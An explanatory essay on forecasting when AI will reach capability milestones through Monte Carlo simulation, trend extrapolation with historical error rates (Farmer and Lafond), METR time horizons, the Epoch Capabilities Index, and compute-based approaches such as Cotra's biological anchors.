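# Forecasting AI capability milestones by simulation from past progress data

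## How a simulation turns past data into a range of dates

A capability milestone is a defined level of AI ability, such as completing software jobs that would take a skilled person a month. Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach a milestone by measuring how fast AI systems have improved so far. A computer then simulates thousands of possible futures, each with a rate of improvement drawn at random from a plausible range, and records the date each one reaches the milestone. The forecast is the full set of dates, which forecasters usually summarize as a middle value and a range around it. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, is much older than AI forecasting.

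Project planners were already using simulation on schedules in the early 1960s. A few years before, the US Navy had built the Polaris missile with the help of PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique). Planners gave every task an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic duration, and a formula combined these into an expected finishing date. In the simulated versions, planners instead drew a duration for every task, worked out when the project would end, and repeated the process. This corrected a bias in the formula, which was based only on the chain of tasks that was longest on average. When several chains run side by side and all of them must finish, the one that turns out slowest sets the date, so the formula's dates were too early. AI forecasters adopted the same method, but nobody has seen an AI pass the milestones they are forecasting, whereas project planners have usually seen similar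 tasks done before.

The forecast date depends heavily on how the forecaster words the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The two milestones sound nearly alike, but their dates are 69 years apart. Wording matters less when a milestone is defined by a number, which is one reason forecasters rely on two numerical measures of AI progress.

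### The time horizon

Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, soon stop being informative because models get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody could forecast how the models of 2027 would score on tests that did not exist yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem by grading tasks according to how long they take people.

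Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts, and the length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a curve:

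P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same fitted curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

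GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release dates, the horizons fell close to a straight line, which means they grew exponentially, doubling every 207 days. METR (2026) later refitted the trend with a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days from both the old set and the new one. The doubling time is usually rounded to seven months.

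A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who have no prior familiarity with the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A one-month horizon is therefore closer to a month of work by a newcomer than by someone who already knows the project.

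Long horizons are hard to measure because somebody has to find long tasks and time people on them. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that November, used tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

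Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built its measure without timing anyone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took 1,324 existing scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit estimates all these values together, because a benchmark counts as hard if strong models do badly on it, and a model counts as strong if it does well on hard benchmarks. This is possible because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-5 have no informative test in common, since any test that challenges one is far too hard or trivial for the other, but a chain of intermediate models, each sharing informative benchmarks with the next, connects them.

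A benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability, matters as well as its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The published index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a score relative to those two, with a 90% interval. Each update refits everything, so an old model's score can change when new results come in for other models.

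The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. This relationship may change in the future.

### How the models behind the data learn

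Each series includes models trained in different ways. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. The first one available to the public was a preview of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to it and says it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.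 METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on several measures from about the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster must therefore decide which period's data to draw from.

### From a doubling time to a date

The milestone in this example is a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, the number of hours in a working month. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used this threshold, partly because a new employee begins to be useful after about a month. The paper's first version put the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes, which this example rounds to one hour in March 2025.

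Going from one hour to 167 hours takes log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is 7.4 times the doubling time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole period since 2019, and possibly four months in 2024. A doubling time of seven months puts the milestone about 52 months away, in July 2029, while four months puts it about 30 months away, in September 2027, nearly two years earlier.

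In a simulation, forecasters don't have to choose between them, because they can treat the doubling time as uncertain. They commonly use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits a doubling time because it never produces a negative number and because it treats errors as multiples, so a doubling time of twice the median is as far out as one of half the median. Half of the draws fall on either side of the median. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so if the forecaster has judged well, the true value should fall below it one time in ten and above it equally often.

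Suppose, purely for illustration, that the forecaster's 80% interval for the doubling time runs from four months to seven. The median of the lognormal is then the geometric mean of the two, about 5.3 months. The computer draws a doubling time, multiplies it by 7.4, writes down the date, and repeats this 10,000 times. Sorted from earliest to latest, the dates come out like this:

| Share of runs that arrive sooner | Doubling time (months) | Months after March 2025 | Date |
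|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 | 27 | June 2027 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 30 | September 2027 |
| 25% | 4.6 | 34 | January 2028 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 39 | June 2028 |
| 75% | 6.1 | 45 | December 2028 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 52 | July 2029 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 56 | November 2029 |

The forecaster would report a median of June 2028 and an 80% interval from September 2027 to July 2029. The dates extend further after the median than before it, with the 5% mark 12 months earlier and the 95% mark 17 months later.

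This example doesn't need simulation, because with one uncertain input and a fixed multiplier, a calculator is enough to produce the table. Simulation is useful when there are several uncertain inputs, and here the starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger who reanalyzed METR's data, calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. We can therefore model the March 2025 horizon as lognormal as well, with a median of one hour and an 80% interval from half an hour to two hours. Across that interval, the number of doublings still needed varies from about 6.4 to 8.4. Each run draws a starting point and a doubling time independently and combines them into a date, and the 80% interval for the date widens to roughly July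 2027 to August 2029.

That is only two or three months wider than before, because independent errors partly cancel and the largest one dominates the total. Published forecasts may have a dozen or more inputs, but the procedure is the same, and one or two inputs often account for most of the spread.

### Noise, parameters and the model itself

The spread in such a forecast can come from three sources, and they behave very differently.

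The simplest source of uncertainty is noise around the trend. Even if progress followed a perfect exponential, individual releases would land above or below the line, and METR would measure each of them with some error. The o3 model, for example, was well above the long-run trend. Much of the measurement error is shared, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in the position of any one model on it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% across all its variations.

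The next source of uncertainty is the trend's parameters, here the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for it. Varying the doubling time across that range alone moves the date in the example from July 2028 to January 2030. The interval excludes the four-month rate (about 122 days) because the researchers calculated how precisely the data determine a single slope since 2019, which assumes that the slope has been constant.

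The model itself may be wrong. Progress may be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the working-month milestone arrives after 38 months rather than 52, in May 2028. Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted partly to the easier range could overestimate the pace of future progress. Time horizons on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI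 are Wrong* argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply.

In the example, the model is the assumption that 7.4 doublings of equal length separate March 2025 from the milestone. All 10,000 runs use that assumption, so the spread of dates does not reflect any doubt about it. A forecaster can add a second model, say by having 40% of the runs follow the superexponential curve, but must set the 40% by judgment. Kwa and colleagues also ran a simulated extrapolation, and noted that most of their uncertainty came from two things it left out: changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real ones.

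More runs reduce only the error from using a finite number of random draws. In the one-input example, the median date from 100 runs would typically be off by about a month from the value that infinitely many runs would give. With 10,000 runs the error is about three days, and with a million it is about eight hours. The 80% interval stays 22 months wide regardless of the number of runs. Better measurements can reduce the noise, and more years of data can make the estimate of the slope more precise, provided that the slope does not change in the meantime. Only evidence from outside the simulation can settle whether the model is right.

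Forecasters disagree mainly about how to handle that last doubt. Some extend the measured trend and base the width of the range on how wrong such extensions have been in the past. Others simulate the causes of progress, such as computing power, research effort and AI's own help with research, because a trend line alone doesn't account for them, a limitation Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their own projection. Skeptics hold that the data cannot support any date, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

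## The case for extrapolating the trend with its past errors

A forecaster who only extends a trend needs to know the average pace of past change and the size of the errors that such extensions have made before. The forecaster doesn't need to know the causes of progress, and people who know them well can still forecast badly. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites that example and measures how well a forecaster would have done by ignoring expert opinion and extending the trend.

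### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond forecast the unit cost of technologies, such as the price of a transistor or of a watt of solar capacity. Many such costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of the cost falls along a rough line. They modeled that logarithm, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. The noise, *n*(*t*), is a random amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with variance σ². (Here σ is the typical size of a year's noise, not the S-shaped function in the benchmark formulas.)

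A forecaster who fits a line through the points expects the series to return to that line after an unusually good year. In a random walk, the next year starts from the new level, so surprises accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiplies by τ, and adds the result to the latest value. The variance of the forecast error is then:

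σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term, τ, comes from future noise. Each year adds an independent shock with variance σ², so the variances sum to τσ² over τ years. Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would face this error.

The second term, τ²/*m*, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/*m*. Forecasting τ years ahead multiplies the estimate by τ and its variance by τ². With five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years. At 20 years the first is 20 and the second is 80, so most of the error in a long forecast from a short history comes from uncertainty about the drift.

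The forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few changes, so the bell curve is replaced by Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails. With five changes, this doubles the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated σ.

Real shocks also tend to affect the next year's changes too. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this autocorrelation by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock recur the following year. If θ is 0.63, a shock of size 1 moves the cost by 1.63 in total, which contributes 1.63² ≈ 2.66 to the long-run variance. But the year-to-year changes the forecaster sees have a variance of only 1 + 0.63² ≈ 1.40. Squared errors at long range are therefore about 1.9 times as large as the simple formula implies.

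### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with cost histories for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household goods and foods. They dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, such as crude oil and nuclear electricity. For each of the other 53, they took every possible past date as a starting point, estimated the drift and noise from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

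Most of the series were far too short to test the error formula on individually, since many covered only 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond could pool the errors from every technology and forecasting distance because, under the formula, they all follow the same distribution once each is divided by its expected size.

The average squared error grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts. When it ignored autocorrelation, the formula understated squared errors by about a factor of two. With θ at 0.63, it matched them across nearly all 20 years, and the pooled errors were statistically consistent with the predicted distribution. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest distances, but the bias up to 11 years was small enough to be due to chance.

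The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit these same errors. The average θ from the individual series was only about 0.25, which is inconsistent with the pooled errors. Still, adjusting a single number could not have guaranteed a good fit at all 20 distances or the right shape for the distribution.

Some of the 53 series contain obvious structural breaks, where the cost starts falling at a new rate. Farmer and Lafond didn't model the breaks, but the 6,391 forecasts include those that spanned one, so the measured error includes the breaks' effect. Forecasts also improved as the number of past changes they used grew from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if the drift stayed constant. So in this collection, it was better to use the long-run slope than the latest one.

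Farmer and Lafond used this method to forecast the price of solar panels. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt, and over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. Extending that trend gives a median of roughly 15 cents per watt in 2030, with about a 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. Without the correction for autocorrelation, that chance drops to about 1% but the median stays the same, so the correction matters only for estimating unlikely outcomes.

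### Adding a cause made little difference

Forecasts based on experience, the best-known candidate for a cause of progress, did only slightly better than a plain time trend in a backtest. Since the 1930s researchers have observed that the cost of many products falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called the experience curve, or Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of backtest as before on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier set. They gave the experience curve a large advantage by giving it the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have.

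The two methods give similar forecasts because cumulative production grows steadily, since adding up many years of output smooths out the good and bad ones. In the experience-curve model, the yearly change in log cost is a constant times the yearly growth of cumulative production, plus noise. The error variance has the same form as before, except that the second term becomes the square of total future production growth, divided by the sum of the squares of past yearly growth. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, this term is (τ*r*)² divided by *m**r*², which again equals τ²/*m*. For solar panels, the two methods projected yearly declines in log price of 0.1209 and 0.1213.

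An earlier test by Alberth in 2008, however, found experience curves far superior to a time trend. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their data came from published experience curves, so the sample probably favors products that had one. Their result is still a serious challenge to the idea that a more detailed model must forecast better. When the driver of progress has itself been growing exponentially, knowing the date gives a forecaster nearly the same information as knowing the driver.

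### METR's extrapolation of the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR, is the most influential use of trend extrapolation in AI. It uses four steps to forecast when AI will be able to complete tasks that take humans a month.

METR first scored every AI attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, it set the passing mark at human performance. It then fitted the S-shaped curve to find each model's 50% horizon. Many tasks come in families, such as crosswords of several sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the others. To stop large families from dominating the results, METR weighted each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size.

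The paper then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Its first version estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, close to the 207 days in the later version.

METR calculated that interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data. It drew task families at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then drew tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks. METR repeated this 10,000 times, recalculating the horizons and the slope each time. The spread of slopes showed how much the result depended on the particular tasks and attempts.

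To forecast when AI models would reach a one-month horizon, METR added more sources of variation. It resampled the models, multiplied task lengths by random factors to imitate errors in the human timings, and varied some technical choices in the fit. The central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Most of the interval's width came from the limited set of tasks and attempts. When METR used only the six models from 2024 and 2025, the forecast moved much earlier, with half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

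The forecast date depends far more on the slope than on the starting point. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, those eight doublings would take 4.8 years. If METR had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would slip by only 0.6 years, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

METR therefore put much of its effort into checking the slope. In its exploratory work, nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, but the 2024 models alone gave three months. METR judged the estimate too unstable to extrapolate, so it wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models back to GPT-2. The doubling time since 2019 was 212 days, close to the 191 days for recent models on longer tasks.

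METR also scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as unusual situations or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. If that holds more widely, performance on real work would lag behind the benchmark by a fixed number of doublings, which would delay milestones without changing the slope of the trend. But the tasks were less messy than some real work. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

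Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, later defended the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and the extrapolated date of about 2030 for a one-month horizon, but not the exact horizon of any particular model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa worried most about the shortage of long tasks. METR had human timings for few of its long tasks, so a consistent error in the estimated lengths could distort any apparent acceleration in 2025. Kwa estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with the growth of about two and a half times that the long-run trend implied.

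### What METR's interval would look like with accumulating errors

METR fitted a line, so its interval covers uncertainty about the line's position and slope. The interval doesn't account for future shocks that accumulate, which the τ term in Farmer and Lafond's formula covers. A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's approach would give a wider range.

How much wider depends on σ, which nobody can estimate well from so short a history. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Hard disks improved by 0.58 a year in log terms, with yearly noise of 0.32. If AI's time horizon has the same ratio of noise to drift, a doubling time of 207 days, or a drift of 1.22 a year, implies noise of about 0.67. Starting from one hour in March 2025, with six yearly changes to learn from, the formula then gives an 80% interval for the one-month horizon from about December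 2027 to February 2032. That interval is about four years wide, compared with two for METR's, and autocorrelation would widen it further.

METR's close fit to a steady trend doesn't rule out this much noise. The line had an R² of at least 0.96, but a random walk with a drift of 1.22 and noise of 0.67 would also typically produce an R² of about 0.96 over six years, because the drift is so large compared with the random movement around it.

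Later extrapolations have the same gap. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to horizons of a workday, a week, a month and a year. It resamples the models 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentile ranges. These ranges reflect differences among the chosen models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks, the largest source of uncertainty in METR's analysis. The paper presents its dates as conditional on the fitted trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

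### The same method on capability scores

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the combined benchmark score that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using only models that were the best available when they came out, they found that the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

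At that rate, the score would reach about 4.4 by October 2028. Three years at 0.55 a year would add 1.65 to GPT-5's score, bringing it to 4.3, but the paper's chart shows a rise of 1.8. This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the slope, which alone changes the result by about 0.3 either way.

A score of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues converted the forecast into a time horizon and got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is nearly a year of full-time work, so these seem to be weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks.

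This trend is much faster than METR's. By the same formula, a one-month horizon of 167 hours corresponds to a score of about 3.74. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier reaches that score two years after GPT-5, in about August 2027. METR's central estimate was late 2029, and August 2027 is well outside its 80% interval. The two groups used related data and the same basic method, but 0.55 units a year means a doubling time of about four months, compared with METR's seven. The gap between their slopes is larger than the uncertainty either group calculated for its own.

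Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and give several reasons why it could fail. It doesn't model what drives the trend, so it would miss a slowdown in the growth of computing power or a speed-up from AI helping with research. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning and are often unrealistic, and one number cannot describe everything a model can do. In a backtest, a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, so the small error is encouraging, though this is only one test from one starting date.

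### From solar panels to AI

The technology studies are convincing because they contain thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, while AI has almost none. If we put METR's series through the same procedure, using five yearly changes to forecast later years, the seven yearly values from 2019 to 2025 allow only one forecast, one year ahead. Quarterly data would give more forecasts, but they would cover the same period. We also can't pool AI's own series as if they were separate technologies, because the time horizon and the capability score track many of the same models, and a single advance in training can move both at once.

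Someone extending an AI trend must therefore rely on past forecast errors for other technologies. This assumes that AI progress follows the same kind of random process, with its own drift and noise. Farmer and Lafond call this assumption bold even for the 53 technologies they studied, though they think the results support it.

There is reason to doubt that the record of past forecast errors extends to AI. The record excludes technologies whose complete histories showed no improvement, but a forecaster partway through those histories couldn't have known which technologies would stall. It therefore probably understates the error in extrapolating trends that look good so far, as AI's does.

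Another problem is that doublings of the time horizon may not be equivalent, whereas an inflation-adjusted dollar per watt is the same unit in 1980 and 2010. Nguyen and Fithian found that some ranges of task length are much easier to cross than others, so steady underlying progress could show up as a change of slope. Farmer and Lafond's data had a similar problem, since products such as televisions improved in quality while their prices fell, and they expected cleaner data to improve the forecasts.

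The usual reply is that short data series are a reason to prefer a simple trend, which has only a drift and a noise level to estimate. Each additional parameter is another source of error. Lafond and colleagues note that on series as short as theirs, fitting more than one parameter often made forecasts worse. METR reasoned the same way about more flexible curves. A double exponential can reproduce any exponential and also bend upward, so it can never fit worse, but with about a dozen frontier models METR expected it to fit noise. The early part of a curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential, and the data can't show when the leveling would begin.

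This is a good argument against estimating a bend from a dozen points, but a much weaker one for concluding that there is no bend. More flexible models can also predict better when there is enough data. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line link between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and their horizon estimates did better in cross-validation, which scores a model on results left out of the fit. They had hundreds of tasks, whereas the line through release dates has far fewer points.

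The case depends mostly on whether future breaks in AI progress will resemble those in the historical record. If they are about as large and as frequent, a wide enough interval allows for them without the forecaster having to foresee any particular one. How often intervals fail after a larger break is a separate problem. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and consumer products that play no part in their own improvement. Computer hardware is an exception, since engineers use computers to design better ones. Farmer and Lafond mention studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computing over long periods, and they suggest a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for spans of up to 50 years.

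The experience-curve results also depended on steady growth in production. If yearly production had leveled off, cumulative production would have grown by a smaller percentage each year. Wright's law would then have predicted slower and slower declines in cost, while the time trend would have predicted the same rate of decline as before. In AI, computing power plays the role of production. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the computation used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. METR was unsure whether it could grow by many more factors of ten within five years, and expected limits on it to slow the time horizon's growth somewhat. METR also expected AI's help with research to speed up progress once horizons reached tens of hours. Extrapolating the trend alone accounts for neither effect.

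## The case for simulating causes: forecasts built on computing power

A trend in AI capability lasts only as long as its causes do. Some forecasters therefore simulate the causes, mainly computing power and better algorithms, and use them to estimate when a milestone will be reached.

### Abilities that have no trend yet

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. But for tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extrapolate. For example, current systems would score close to zero on a good robotics test, and a straight line through such scores could put success centuries away.

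Erdil gives several examples of forecasts that failed for this reason. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come toward human-level ability over the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or more. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and image generation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He multiplied the share of work exposed to existing language models by the share of that work worth automating and by the likely savings. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a somewhat better language model, but expects AI to gain abilities within ten years that nobody would have included in the calculation.

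METR's time horizon partly avoids the problem, because its trend can be extended to month-long software jobs even though no model could do them when METR fitted the trend. But this works only for the kinds of work in METR's task set.

For abilities without a trend, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough with a good algorithm. Developers can already match the brain's computation and, for most tasks, its training data, so they lack only the algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. Erdil assumes that to find one, developers will need somewhere between the 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations they have used so far and that maximum, with each tenfold increase equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If their total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will complete three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases.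 This gives them a chance of success of up to 20%, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model.

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 10³⁵, the same reasoning would give a chance of at least 33% before the halving. Erdil also expects developers to make up for worse algorithms with more computation, which would raise the probability by an unknown amount.

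### The biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind also starts from the brain. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast combines estimates of how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms and how much a developer could afford in each later year.

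The first quantity was harder to estimate because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra based her estimates on biology, and they varied widely depending on what counted as training. A human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its most productive age. That makes 10²⁴ operations, about ten times what GPT-3's training took. Cotra expected AI training to be much less efficient than a child's learning, so she centered this estimate about a thousand times higher. Her largest estimate counted evolution as training. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, and Cotra estimated that they collectively performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, for a total of 10⁴¹.

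Three of the anchors assume a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation as the brain, and estimate the cost of training it:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the number of operations the network performs in a subjective second. A subjective second is the time the network takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for *F* was 10¹⁶. *P* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of training examples, where *K* is a constant and α is about 0.8, so larger networks need more examples.

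*H* is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word might take about a second of experience, while learning to acquire new skills over months might take years. *H* differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished model can do. Cotra called *H* the biggest source of uncertainty and split its possible values into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand.

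The genome anchor also assumes that each example takes years of experience, but it sets the number of parameters in the network to the number of bytes in the human genome, only about 7.5 × 10⁸. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
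| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Genome-sized set of parameters, examples of years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
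| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra also adjusted for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI yet. The game-playing system AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million to train. If that much computation were nearly enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have spent the extra money. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ operations and discounted those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

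Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgments. But the final date may not depend on them very much, because the anchors that require little compute and those that require a lot roughly cancel out. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

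### From a requirement to a probability for each year

Three rates of change determine what a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that differed by anchor. Until a limit is reached, the three rates together multiply effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.4 each year.

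For each year, the model finds the share of each anchor's distribution that a developer could afford, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

P(affordable by year *y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(requirement under anchor *i* in year *y* ≤ computation affordable in year *y*)

As a rough example, a budget of one percent of the largest economy in 2050 would be about $500 billion if that economy grew by 3% a year. Cotra started from about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025, and ten halvings of the price raise that to 4 × 10²⁰, so the budget buys about 2 × 10³² operations. If better algorithms halve the number of operations required every three years from 2020, without any limit, the requirement falls about a thousandfold by 2050. The medium-horizon median then falls to 3 × 10³¹ operations, which is affordable. The long-horizon median falls to 10³⁴, about 50 times too expensive, and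 the evolution median remains far too expensive.

The full model, with its limits on algorithmic gains, gives about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 and then moved to 2040 in a 2022 update.

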